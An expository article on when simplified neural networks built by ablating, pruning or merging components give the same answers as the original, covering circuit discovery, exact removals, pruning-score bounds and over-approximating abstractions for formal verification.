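# Soundness of simplified explanations of neural networks made by discarding components

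## What it means for a simplified network to give the same answers

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit a body of examples. Nobody writes down the steps of the resulting computation, and they are hard to infer from millions or billions of weights. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to identify these steps. They often choose one behaviour, delete the parts of the network that seem to play no role in it, and study what remains.

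In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They kept 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts that move information from one word to another. They inferred a short procedure from the roles of those heads: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The procedure explains GPT-2 small only if the 26 heads alone do what the whole network does. This condition is called soundness, but "does the same" means little until somebody specifies the questions on which the two should agree.

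### Components, circuits and ablation

A feedforward network computes from input to output without loops. Each unit takes a weighted sum of values from the layer before, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A unit's output on a given input is its activation. The whole calculation can be drawn as a graph, with a node for each value and an arrow from each value to those that depend on it. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can be drawn the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a transformer's attention heads and blocks of neurons all read from one running sum and add their results back to it, so an early part can feed any later one directly.

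A component is any part of this graph that a researcher can remove or overwrite on its own: a neuron, a convolution filter (a small pattern detector in an image network), an attention head, or a connection between any of these. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) lets the user choose how finely to divide the graph into components. A circuit is the subset of components that the researcher keeps to explain a behaviour.

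A circuit cannot run on its own, because its components still take inputs from the discarded ones. Ablation supplies these inputs by overwriting each discarded component's activation with a replacement value, so that the activation no longer carries information about the network's input. The replacement value may be zero, the component's average activation over some collection of inputs, or its activation on a different input. The circuit and its replacement values together form the simplified model, which can run. Researchers also build simplified models by merging components or replacing them with simpler ones. Wang and colleagues call ablation "knockout", and Hadad and colleagues call it "patching".

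When the replacement value is a constant c, the component can be removed from the network. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) describes how to remove a single unit by multiplying c by the unit's outgoing weights and adding the products to the next layer's biases. The smaller network computes exactly the same function as the larger network with that unit fixed at c.

Ablation is a special case of intervention. To intervene on a network is to set an internal value by hand and let the rest of the network compute from it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats the network as a system of equations, one for each value. An intervention replaces the equation for the chosen value with a constant, so that nothing upstream affects that value any longer and everything downstream is computed using the constant. If the constant comes from running the same network on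 another input, the operation is called an interchange intervention.

Researchers use interventions for two purposes that are easy to confuse. They permanently ablate the discarded components to build the simplified model. They also compare that model with the original by setting a retained component to the same value in both, but this intervention lasts only for one test.

### Soundness and its queries

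Let M be the original network, S the simplified one, and Q a set of questions, or queries, that can be put to both. S is sound for M over Q if S(q) = M(q) for every q in Q. A looser version allows the two answers to differ by up to a fixed tolerance δ. Soundness depends on Q as well as on the two networks, so a claim of soundness is incomplete unless it specifies Q.

The LessWrong essay *public static what is abstraction* describes abstraction in general in a similar way, with a low-level model, a set of queries Q, and a high-level model that keeps only the information needed to answer them. It also points out that almost any model can pass as a simplification of any other if someone chooses Q afterwards from the questions the simplified model happens to get right. The choice of Q therefore has to rest on something else, such as how people will use the explanation.

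The simplest comparison is whether the original and simplified networks give the same output on one input. Anyone can check this for a finite list of inputs by running both networks on each one. Circuit studies differ in how many inputs they use. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a single prompt from circuits for a task, with a dataset of prompts representing the task.

A query can also cover a region of inputs. Hadad and colleagues require the circuit's output to stay within δ of the network's at every point in a ball of radius ε around each of several sample inputs. Confirming this requires a proof, because each ball contains infinitely many points and the models can only be run on finitely many of them.

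Other queries have yes-or-no answers, such as whether every input in a region leads to an output within safe limits. Programs called neural network verifiers answer these queries. Some simplifications have only one-sided soundness, which means that a "yes" for the simplified model guarantees a "yes" for the original, but a "no" leaves the original's answer unknown. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) proves this kind of soundness for networks with merged neurons.

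The remaining kind of query asks for the output after an intervention on an internal value, which must still exist in the simplified model so that it can be set there. Causal abstraction, the theory that Geiger and colleagues develop, deals with agreement on such queries. Asiaee notes that it often involves the same deletion as pruning, which shrinks networks so that they need less computation to run. The two differ in how they test the result, since pruning requires the same predictions and causal abstraction requires the same answers under intervention.

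### One deletion, judged by different queries

A network with one input and two internal values is enough to show how much hangs on Q. Take x between 0 and 1, and let

h = x,  d = ReLU(h − 2),  y = h + d.

For x in [0, 1], h − 2 lies between −2 and −1. ReLU turns it into 0, so d adds nothing to y. Deleting d, which is the same as ablating it with replacement value 0, leaves the simplified model y = h.

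| Query | Original | Without d |
|---|---|---|
| Output at x = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Largest output for x in [0, 1] | 1 | 1 |
| Is y at most 1 for every x in [0, 1]? | yes | yes |
| Output at x = 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Is y at most 3 for every x in [0, 3]? | no | yes |
| Output at x = 0.4 with h set to 3 | 4 | 3 |

The simplified model is exactly sound for queries that concern only outputs for x in [0, 1]. At x = 3 it is wrong by 1 because d has become active, and over [0, 3] it gives a false "yes" to a question about limits. In the bottom row, x stays within its permitted range, but the models still disagree because setting h to 3 by hand creates an internal state that no permitted input produces. A perfect match on every permitted input therefore does not guarantee a match under intervention.

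Allowing a tolerance moves the boundary but does not remove it. For x above 2 the error is x − 2, so with δ = 0.1 the deletion is sound only for inputs up to 2.1. Whether deleting d is sound therefore depends on the inputs and the tolerance.

### Small circuits, high scores, clear explanations

Papers on circuits also report other desirable properties, which are easily mistaken for soundness. One is minimality, which concerns size. The full network is perfectly sound but may be far from minimal. Hadad and colleagues define minimality relative to a separate test of faithfulness, and their toy network shows how little one condition determines the other. In it, six nodes depend on two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and feed an exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when an odd number of the values it receives are 1. One node carries x₂, two carry x₁, two carry the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂, and one is always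 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂.

Keeping only the node that carries x₂ gives the right output on all four possible inputs. So does keeping one of the x₁ nodes and one of the nodes that combine x₁ and x₂. These two circuits share no nodes, and both are exactly sound for input–output queries. The second is twice the size of the first, but removing any part of either would make it unsound. A sound circuit is therefore not necessarily the only explanation, even when nothing more can be removed from it.

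A faithfulness score measures how closely a circuit and the full network agree on a sample. A high score is evidence of soundness but does not prove it, and the strength of that evidence depends heavily on what the score compares. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), the score is the probability that the circuit assigns to the word "eat" divided by the probability that the full model assigns to it. A circuit of 11 neurons, with all other neurons set to zero, scored 0.95, so its probability for "eat" was 95% of the full model's. The score does not measure how the circuit distributes the remaining probability over other words.

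A score of task performance can also mislead when the simplified network does better than the original. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) measures a language model's margin in favour of the right label when the prompt supplies labelled examples. On one kind of label, the intact model had a margin of 0.55. A circuit of 189 attention heads, with the remaining heads replaced by values from other inputs, had a margin of 0.89. The circuit performs the task better, but the difference of 0.34 is an error if the circuit is meant to give the same answers as the model. Wang and colleagues count a circuit as faithful if it can perform the task as well as the whole model, so a circuit that outperforms the model meets their standard.

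Many scores are also averages, so a circuit whose outputs are too high on some inputs and too low on others can appear to match the network perfectly. Comparing the two on a single input doesn't solve this problem. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that agreement on one sample is very weak evidence of whether the circuit and network compute in similar ways, because adding connections to a circuit can push its output on that sample away from the full model's even as the circuit as a whole gets closer to the full computation.

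A sound explanation is not necessarily easy to understand. Geiger and colleagues remark that in one sense researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a network, since they can inspect all its weights. The complete list of weights is a sound account of the network, but it doesn't help anyone understand it. Barez and colleagues worry about the opposite failure. They find that interpretability papers often demonstrate how informative an explanation is to people and pay less attention to whether it matches the model, and they write that this favours persuasive explanations.

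### The usual argument for discarding

Nobody can run every query of interest on a network of realistic size, so the case for a circuit is usually indirect. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine that earlier studies followed. The researcher picks a behaviour, a dataset of prompts that brings it out, and a metric for how strongly the model shows it. The researcher then chooses the units to study, such as whole attention heads or single neurons, overwrites them one after another, and removes those that don't matter.

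Conmy and colleagues automated the last step with an algorithm called ACDC, which works backwards from the output. At each connection, it replaces the connection's value with its value on a corrupted prompt, where the behaviour is absent, and measures how much further the output probabilities move from those of the full model. If the increase is below a threshold τ, ACDC removes the connection permanently. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the same threshold rule.

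Because ACDC tests each connection on the network as already pruned, the total drift on the dataset stays below τ times the number of removals. With nearly 32,000 removals, that limit can permit a large drift. Edge attribution patching, a faster method that Barez and colleagues also describe, estimates the effect of every connection in the full network at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass. A researcher can then keep the connections with the highest scores. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, for models above 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits recovered 79–99% of the original accuracy, while circuits of the same size from a refinement of edge attribution patching recovered 2–15%. These figures do not separate the effect of errors in the estimates from the effect of removing so many connections together.

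Stripped down, the argument starts from a measurement, that each discarded component had little effect, and ends with the claim that the simplified model answers as the original does. Four premises connect the two:

1. Components that matter little when they go one at a time also matter little when they all go together.
2. The replacement value is neutral: it takes away what the component carried about the input and adds no disturbance of its own.
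3. The tested queries are representative of all the queries in the stated set.
4. The chosen components are the right units, the parts into which the network's computation really divides.

*Optimal Brain Damage*, an early pruning paper by Le Cun, Denker and Solla, explicitly treated the premise about joint removal as an approximation. It assumed that deleting several weights raises the error by the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone, which neglects interactions between deletions. Self-repair, in which a behaviour partly survives an ablation because other components' contributions change, affects whether this premise holds. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so that each neuron takes part in several, matters for the choice of units.

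For the network with h and d, all four premises hold if the queries are outputs for x in [0, 1]. There is only one deletion, so no interaction can arise. On every such input, d already equals its replacement value, 0. Tests at all points in the range give the same result, and d is a separate part with its own role. If we add x = 3 to the query set, the measurements from [0, 1] still show that d has no effect, but they no longer represent the set, and the conclusion is false.

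## Removals that change nothing, and bounds on those that change little

Deleting d from the small network above was safe over [0, 1] because d equalled 0 there, as a line of algebra confirms without any test. A few other conditions permit exact removal if the queries concern only inputs and outputs. When a removal meets none of these conditions, researchers need an estimate of how far the simplified model can deviate from the original.

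### Four exact removals

Before applying its nonlinearity, a unit in the next layer computes

u = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … ,

where b is its bias, the a's are activations in the layer before, and the w's are the weights on them. In a layered network, neuron i influences later values only through terms of the form wᵢaᵢ. If adjusted weights and biases supply the same amount without neuron i, then u keeps its value, and so does everything computed from u. Each of the four proofs consists of finding that adjustment.

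The simplest case is a neuron with no path to the output. Removing it leaves the output unchanged for every input, and no adjustment is necessary. This is true if all its outgoing weights are 0, because then wᵢaᵢ = 0 whatever aᵢ is. It is also true if its nonzero outgoing weights lead only to other neurons with no path to the output.

A neuron can also be constant, with aᵢ = c for every input in the domain. It then adds a fixed amount wᵢc to the unit it feeds, and that amount can be moved into the unit's bias. Suppose a neuron always has the value 3 and feeds a unit with bias 1 through a weight of 2. It contributes 6, so deleting it and raising the bias to 7 leaves the unit unchanged. The smaller network matches the original only on inputs where the neuron has that value. If the neuron's incoming weights are all 0, the networks match on every input. A ReLU neuron with other incoming weights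 is constant only on inputs for which it outputs 0. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020) therefore distinguishes equivalence on all inputs from local equivalence on a domain, such as images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

Two neurons in the same layer can be merged without changing the network's output if their activations are always equal. If aᵢ = aⱼ, then wᵢaᵢ + wⱼaⱼ = (wᵢ + wⱼ)aⱼ, so neuron i can be removed once its outgoing weights are added to neuron j's. Neurons with the same incoming weights and bias have equal activations on every input. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) merges neurons whose activations are equal on a chosen set of inputs, and its proof covers only that set. It also bounds the error from merging neurons whose activations are nearly equal.

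Merging sometimes shows that both neurons can be removed. If two duplicates have outgoing weights of 5 and −5, the merged neuron has an outgoing weight of 0 and contributes nothing. Deleting only one of the duplicates changes u by 5a, so someone who ablated them one at a time would conclude that both were important. The compression algorithm in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) therefore merges duplicates before it checks for outgoing weights of 0.

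The most general of the four cases is a neuron that is an affine function of kept neurons, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of their activations:

aᵢ = β₀ + Σ βₖaₖ.

When we substitute this into wᵢaᵢ, the bias gains wᵢβ₀ and the weight on each kept neuron k gains wᵢβₖ. Constants and duplicates are special cases. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam look for such relations among ReLU neurons that stay on throughout the domain, because each of these outputs its weighted sum unchanged. For example, if a₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and a₂ = ReLU(2x + 5), both are on for x in [0, 1], and a₂ = 2a₁ + 3 there. If a₂ has outgoing weight 4, we can delete it, add 8 to the outgoing weight of a₁ and add 12 to the next bias. At x = −2, which is outside this interval, a₁ is 0 and a₂ is 1, but the formula gives a₂ = 3.

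As the domain shrinks, more neurons can be removed without changing the network's output. If no ReLU neuron's weighted sum is exactly 0 at a given input, every neuron stays on or stays off close to that input, and the network reduces to one affine function there. That function is a sound explanation within the region but may be wrong outside it.

### How often exact removal is possible

Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, gives a complete list of exact redundancies for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, which squash their input smoothly into the range from −1 to 1. The list builds on a 1992 theorem by Sussmann and has four entries: a unit with zero outgoing weight, a unit with zero incoming weight, two units with equal incoming weights and biases, and two units whose incoming weights and biases are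 each other's negatives. If a network has none of these, no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function on all inputs.

ReLU networks have further redundancies. For every x,

ReLU(−x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 1.

A network containing these four neurons can therefore lose the one on the left, although none of them is constant and no two are duplicates. *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) proves a necessary and sufficient condition for reducing the number of neurons in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The proof that the condition is necessary uses the fact that each ReLU neuron can bend the function only along the boundary where it switches on, so a smaller network with the same output must have its bends in the same places.

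Farrugia-Roberts notes that weight settings with redundancies that hold for all inputs form a set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost surely have no such redundancies. He adds that training doesn't choose weights at random and may favour solutions that need fewer components.

Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam looked for units they could remove from trained networks without changing the output on any permitted image. For each setting, they trained 31 classifiers of handwritten digits with two hidden layers. With 100 units in each layer and ordinary training, they could remove none. They then added ℓ1 regularisation, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. With a small penalty, they could remove an average of 18.6 units from the first layer and 11.1 from the second, and accuracy rose from 98.00% to 98.14%. With a penalty five times as large,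 the averages rose to 36.7 and 24.9, and accuracy fell to 97.14%. Exact simplification thus depended on how the network had been trained, so anyone explaining an existing network trained without such a penalty may find nothing to discard.

### Proving that a neuron is constant

A ReLU neuron never switches on if the largest value its weighted sum can take over the domain is 0 or less. Finding this maximum takes only a short calculation in the first layer, but deeper in the network it depends on which combinations of earlier neurons can be on together. Serra and his co-authors give every neuron a variable that is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, and pass the problem to a mixed-integer optimisation solver.

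Proving that a neuron is stable takes much more work than showing that it isn't. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* that two inputs are enough to refute stability, one that switches the neuron on and one that switches it off, while a proof has to cover every input in the domain. Their algorithm first runs the training set to eliminate neurons that it switches both on and off. It then repeatedly searches for an input that puts as many of the undecided neurons as possible into a state not yet seen. When no input can put any of them into a new state, the remaining neurons are provably stable. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, this was a median of 183 times faster than the earlier method. For classifiers trained with an ℓ1 penalty too mild to hurt accuracy, the researchers could remove up to 56% of the connections without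 changing any output on the domain.

These networks were small, with at most five hidden layers of 100 units or two of 800. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses a method that needs less computation. It bounds each neuron's value but misses some neurons that never switch on. According to the paper, finding all of them is almost equivalent to solving the full verification problem, and so is generally impractical.

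Sampling inputs is a shortcut that supports a weaker conclusion. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) classes a neuron as almost stable if, for example, it is in the same state on at least 99% of sampled inputs. The method then shifts the neuron's bias to make it fully stable, which changes what it does on the remaining inputs, and removes the neuron if it is always off. Even if a neuron stays off on 1,000 independent samples, the usual 95% confidence limit allows it to switch on for up to about 0.3% of inputs from the same distribution. The samples give no guarantee for inputs from other distributions.

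### Estimating the damage from an inexact removal

Asiaee's causal mechanism reduction uses the same replacements, constants and affine functions of kept units, when they fit only approximately. For each input in a calibration sample, let δ be the replacement values minus the actual activations. The method approximates the resulting harm by

Q = average of ( g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ ).

Here g is the gradient, the rate at which harm changes with each activation, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those rates change. Harm can mean either an increase in the loss, which training minimises, or the squared change in the logits, the raw scores a classifier gives to the possible answers. The formula keeps only the first two terms of a Taylor expansion, so it is most reliable when δ is small.

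Asiaee proves that several existing pruning scores are special cases of Q, each correct under its own assumptions.

| Assumptions | Best replacement | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is loss; g = 0 on every sample; equal curvature throughout | The unit's mean | Var(a), up to a constant factor |
| Harm is squared logit change; logits are affine in a | The unit's mean | Var(a)·‖w‖² |
| Harm is loss; curvature differs between samples | A mean weighted by curvature, corrected for the gradient | The smallest Q that a constant can achieve |
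| The replacement may depend on kept units | A weighted least-squares fit | The weighted error left by the fit |

Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025) use the score in the top row in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*. They delete the neurons whose activations vary least and fold each one's mean activation into the next layer's bias. They call variance the optimal criterion because it equals the expected squared error from replacing an activation with its mean. This is correct for the error in the activation, but the effect on the output also depends on the outgoing weights.

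The score in the second row takes those weights into account. Let a be a unit's activation, ā its mean over inputs, and w the column of weights from the unit to all the logits. Replacing a with ā changes the logits by w(ā − a). The squared length of this change is ‖w‖²(a − ā)², and its average over inputs is Var(a)·‖w‖².

The two scores can rank neurons differently. Suppose neuron A is equally likely to be 0 or 2, so its variance is 1, and its outgoing weight vector has length 0.1. Neuron B is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, so its variance is 0.01, and its outgoing weight vector has length 3. Variance-based pruning removes B first, even though this causes an expected squared logit change of 0.09, compared with 0.01 for removing A.

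The logit score is exact on the calibration sample for a unit in the last hidden layer, because the logits are affine in its activation. For earlier layers, Asiaee uses the effect on the next layer instead. A neuron might then score highly because it greatly changes a later unit's weighted sum, even though that unit stays inactive and outputs zero.

The score also treats removals as independent. For two units, the true squared distortion contains an extra term, 2·Cov(a₁, a₂)·(w₁·w₂). Removing two duplicate units causes twice the squared distortion that their separate scores predict if their outgoing weights are equal, and none if the weights are opposite. Asiaee measured how strongly units interact in the last hidden layer of a small CIFAR-10 classifier, using the matrix of second derivatives for random blocks of 32 units. The size of the off-diagonal entries, which link different units,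 was on average 0.849 times the size of the whole matrix, where 0 would mean no interaction. Adding up separate scores is therefore a poor approximation in that layer.

### From a small logit error to the same answer

A bound on logit error does not directly show whether the two models choose the same answer. Asiaee relates logit error to the choice of answer through the margin m, the gap between the original model's highest and second-highest logits.

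If no logit changes by more than ε, the top logit falls by at most ε and any other rises by at most ε, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2ε. If the original gap m between the top two logits was larger than 2ε, the same logit stays on top. The models' predictions can therefore differ only if m ≤ 2ε or some logit changes by more than ε.

Let D be the expected squared logit distortion, that is, the average squared length of the difference between the two models' logit vectors. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average D exceeds ε² with probability at most D/ε². If any single logit changes by more than ε, the squared length of the whole difference exceeds ε². Adding the two ways to fail gives

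P(agreement) ≥ 1 − P(m ≤ 2ε) − D/ε².

We may choose whichever ε gives the best bound. If every margin is at least 1 and D = 0.01, then as ε approaches 0.5 from below, the middle term is 0 and the last term approaches 0.01/0.25 = 0.04, so the models agree at least 96% of the time. If 5% of the margins fall below 1, the same choice of ε guarantees only 91% agreement. With margins of at least 1, the bound no longer guarantees any agreement once D reaches 0.25.

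The three probabilities, the margins and D must all refer to the distribution that the test cases come from. Asiaee states the result for inputs paired with interchange interventions, and the same proof covers ordinary outputs without the interventions. D measured on unmodified calibration images gives no guarantee for tests that set internal values directly, because those tests can produce combinations of activations that no calibration image did. Estimating D from a sample also introduces sampling error. The average squared distortion could be 0.01 because it is 100 on one input in 10,000 and zero on the rest, and a modest sample would probably contain no such input.

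The bound is uninformative near decision boundaries, where two answers have almost equal scores. For inputs with a margin of 0.02, ε must stay below 0.01, and with D = 0.01 the last term then exceeds 100. The models may well agree on such inputs, but a small logit change can reverse the answer, and D doesn't measure the direction of the change. Exact removals avoid this problem because with D = 0 we can let ε shrink to 0, and the bound then guarantees agreement on every input without a tie.

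### Relevance should not depend on units of measurement

The scale of a ReLU neuron's activation is arbitrary. If we multiply the neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network's output stays the same on every input, but the neuron's activation becomes 10 times as large and its variance 100 times as large.

The effect of removing the neuron hasn't changed either. Its mean is ten times as large and its outgoing weights are a tenth as large, so the same amount is folded into the next bias. The two simplified networks therefore compute the same function and make the same errors. A criterion that keeps the neuron in one network and discards it in the other depends on something irrelevant to soundness. Variance has this defect because the rescaling multiplies it by 100. The score Var(a)·‖w‖² avoids the problem, since ‖w‖² shrinks by the same factor.

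Asiaee tested how much this matters. In the CIFAR-10 classifier's last hidden layer, he multiplied each of the 256 units by its own random factor between 0.01 and 100 and divided its outgoing weights by the same factor. This changed the logits by less than 0.00001. He used each method to choose 128 units to keep, once before the rescaling and once after. He measured the overlap by dividing the number of units in both sets by the number in at least one. For two random halves, this ratio is about a third, since they share about a quarter of the units and together cover about three quarters.

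The logit score kept exactly the same units, an overlap of 1.0, while variance-based pruning scored 0.35, which is about chance. Pruning by weight magnitude scored about the same as variance, at 0.36. With milder factors between 0.1 and 10, variance still scored only 0.37. Results on a deeper network, ResNet-56, were similar.

Asiaee imposed these scales deliberately, so the test doesn't show that variance performs badly on trained networks that haven't been rescaled. On the same classifier without rescaling, the two methods performed nearly equally. With half the units kept, the simplified model agreed with the original in 67.5% of interchange tests for the logit score and 66.6% for variance. After the strongest rescaling, the logit score led by 13 percentage points. The defect also arises only with certain nonlinearities. Farrugia-Roberts's results imply that, in a tanh network with one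 hidden layer and no redundant units, the weights can be changed without changing the function only by swapping units and flipping signs, neither of which alters any unit's variance.

Error bounds can have the same weakness. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, show that a bound based on the ordinary distance between two sets of weights can become arbitrarily loose when someone rescales one of the networks. They multiply the weights along each path from input to output instead, so that scaling factors cancel. When pruning sets a neuron's weights to 0, their result limits the total change in the outputs to

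max(1, largest input value) × sum of |path products| through that neuron,

where the largest input value ignores signs. For a neuron with one input between 0 and 1, no bias, an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.02 to the output, the limit is 0.01. Changing the weights to 5 and 0.002 leaves it at 0.01.

Unlike Asiaee's certificate, this limit holds for each input separately and needs no sample. But it ignores cancellation because it adds absolute values. For example, two duplicates with incoming weights of 1 and outgoing weights of 5 and −5 have a limit of 10 on inputs between 0 and 1, although removing both changes nothing. The theorem also doesn't cover attention, so it doesn't apply to the language models in which researchers found most of the circuits described earlier.

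### Accuracy after fine-tuning

Researchers often fine-tune a network after pruning it, training it briefly so that the remaining weights adjust. Asiaee did this with DeiT-Tiny, a small image-recognition transformer that classified 84.62% of test images correctly. He removed a quarter, half or three quarters of the neurons in the feedforward part of its last block, then fine-tuned each pruned network for ten epochs, or passes through the training data. All six methods of selecting neurons finished within 0.7 percentage points of the original accuracy. Random selection, one of the six, gave the best result in the comparison, 85.30%, when it kept only a quarter of the neurons.

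Random pruning did little damage even before fine-tuning, when it was one of four methods that left accuracy between 83.2% and 84.6%. Fine-tuning made a larger difference for the affine replacements, which had reduced accuracy to between 2.6% and 4.4%. It raised their accuracy to about 85%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences between methods mean little. Asiaee suggests that this part of the network has spare capacity.

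Berisha and colleagues report a recovery of similar size. They pruned DeiT-Base, a bigger model of the same family, by weight magnitude, and its accuracy fell from 81.73% to 0.37%. Ten epochs of fine-tuning, guided by the unpruned model's outputs, raised it to 78.88%.

The network with 0.37% accuracy does not explain how DeiT-Base recognises images. The fine-tuned network does not explain it either, because its success comes from weights that the original never had. It shows that a network of that size and shape can learn the task. To test a simplified network as an explanation, it has to be compared with the original before any retraining.

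Even then, accuracy supports the choice of components only if other choices do worse. If a random half of the neurons does as well as the selected half, that is evidence that the layer has more neurons than it needs, and it gives no reason to think that the selected ones matter more than the rest. Comparing the reduced network's answers with the original's can distinguish better between choices. In Asiaee's interchange tests on the CIFAR-10 classifier, without fine-tuning, the half chosen by the logit score agreed with the original 67.5% of the time, and a random half agreed 53.8% of the time.

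A simplified model can also match the original's accuracy but disagree with it on individual inputs. Two classifiers that are each right on 84.62% of images can disagree on as many as 30.76% of them, if they never make a mistake on the same image. Pruning may also add errors unevenly. Serra and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on compression, note that accuracy losses concentrate in some classes and on inputs that the original network already handled poorly.

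## Reduced networks whose "yes" can be trusted

For some questions, a smaller network is useful even if its outputs differ from the original's. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a network's output can ever exceed a safe limit. If the smaller network's output is always at least as high as the original's, a proof that the smaller network stays within the limit also holds for the original. The smaller network then has one-sided soundness for this question, however large the difference in outputs.

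Researchers in formal verification build such networks to save computing time. A verifier tries to prove that a network's outputs have a given property for every input in a given set, or to find a counterexample, an input for which they don't. A network with n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of neurons that are on and off, and in the worst case the verifier's work grows at that rate, so having fewer neurons can greatly reduce it. The smaller network is called an abstract network. It is also called an over-approximation of the original, because its outputs can differ from the original's only in the direction that makes the property harder to prove.

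### Merging neurons so that the output can only rise

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) introduced a way to merge neurons in a ReLU network without lowering its output on any input. The method is for networks with a single output and properties of the form "the output never exceeds c". Adding a few neurons to the end of a network can put many other properties in this form.

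The method first sorts the hidden neurons by their effect on the output. A neuron is "increasing" if raising its value never lowers the output, and "decreasing" if lowering its value never lowers the output. Many neurons are neither, because they push the output up through some later neurons and down through others. The method splits such a neuron into copies that keep all its incoming weights, and therefore its value, but only the outgoing weights that affect the output in one direction. The split network computes the same function as the original. It can have up to four times as many hidden neurons, because the method also separates positive outgoing weights from negative ones.

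Neurons of the same kind in the same layer can then merge. For two increasing neurons, the merged neuron takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights and the sum of each pair of outgoing weights. An example adapted from the paper has two neurons,

a = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂),  b = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂),  y = 8a + 4b.

The larger incoming weights are 4 and −1, and the outgoing weights add up to 12, so the abstract network is

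ȳ = 12·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂).

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the original network outputs 8·4 + 4·2 = 40 and the abstract network outputs (8 + 4)·4 = 48. The merged neuron's value is never below a or b, so the new total is never below 8a + 4b. For two decreasing neurons, the method takes the smaller of each pair of incoming weights, which again cannot lower the output.

This argument holds only if x₁ and x₂ are non-negative. At x₁ = −1 and x₂ = −2, a is 0 and b is 4, so the original network outputs 16, but the abstract network outputs 0. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so the problem can arise only in the first hidden layer. If the inputs have known lower limits, subtracting each input's limit from it and adjusting the biases removes the problem.

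### False alarms and refinement

Suppose that on some input x₀ the original network gives 3 and the abstract network gives 5. If the property is "never above 10", x₀ is not a counterexample, and a proof that the abstract network satisfies the property also covers the original. If the property is "never above 4", the verifier can return x₀ as a counterexample, because 5 is above 4. Running the original on x₀ gives 3, so the counterexample is spurious. The original may satisfy the property everywhere or break it on some other input, and we cannot determine which by checking x₀ alone.

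The method then refines the abstract network by taking a neuron back out of a merged group. Refinement can lower the abstract network's output, but never below the original's. Elboher and colleagues choose a neuron whose incoming weights, and whose value on the spurious input, differ greatly from those of the merged neuron. If the refined network gives 3.5 on x₀, that input is no longer a counterexample, and the verifier searches again over all inputs. If a counterexample also breaks the property in the original network, the search ends with a definite "no". Because the number of merges is finite, the loop ends with a correct answer provided that the verifier always finishes, though it may have to go back to the full network.

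Elboher and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 hidden neurons. On 90 queries with a limit of 20 hours each, the verifier Marabou solved 35 by itself and 58 with abstraction. On the queries solved both ways, the median time fell from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. The queries were easier even though the abstract networks that settled them were larger than the originals, because splitting neurons had added more than merging removed. The abstract networks had an average of 385 neurons, compared with 310 in the originals, counting inputs and outputs.

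A second test checked whether small changes to the input could change the advice. The abstract networks averaged 104 neurons, and the median time fell from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds. But abstraction solved only 805 of the 900 queries within the time limit, while Marabou alone solved 893. A coarse network can settle an easy query almost at once, but refining it repeatedly can take longer than verifying the original network directly.

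### Deletion with a safe replacement value

Simply deleting neurons can lower or raise a network's output, so it does not guarantee that the reduced network's "yes" is correct. In the earlier network y = h + d, deleting d lowered the output at x = 3, which produced the false "yes" about the limit of 3. In y = h − d, the same deletion would have raised the output, and the only possible error would have been a false alarm. When a researcher deletes many neurons with both kinds of effect, the output can be too low on some inputs and too high on others. Replacing each neuron with its average activation has the same weakness, because the real activation is sometimes above the average and sometimes below it.

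In *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022), Liu, Xing and colleagues make deletion safe by replacing each deleted neuron with a constant chosen according to the neuron's effect. Their "freeze" operation fixes an increasing neuron at an upper bound on its value over the permitted inputs, and a decreasing neuron at a lower bound. They then remove the neuron by folding the constant into the next layer's biases, as in the exact removals described earlier.

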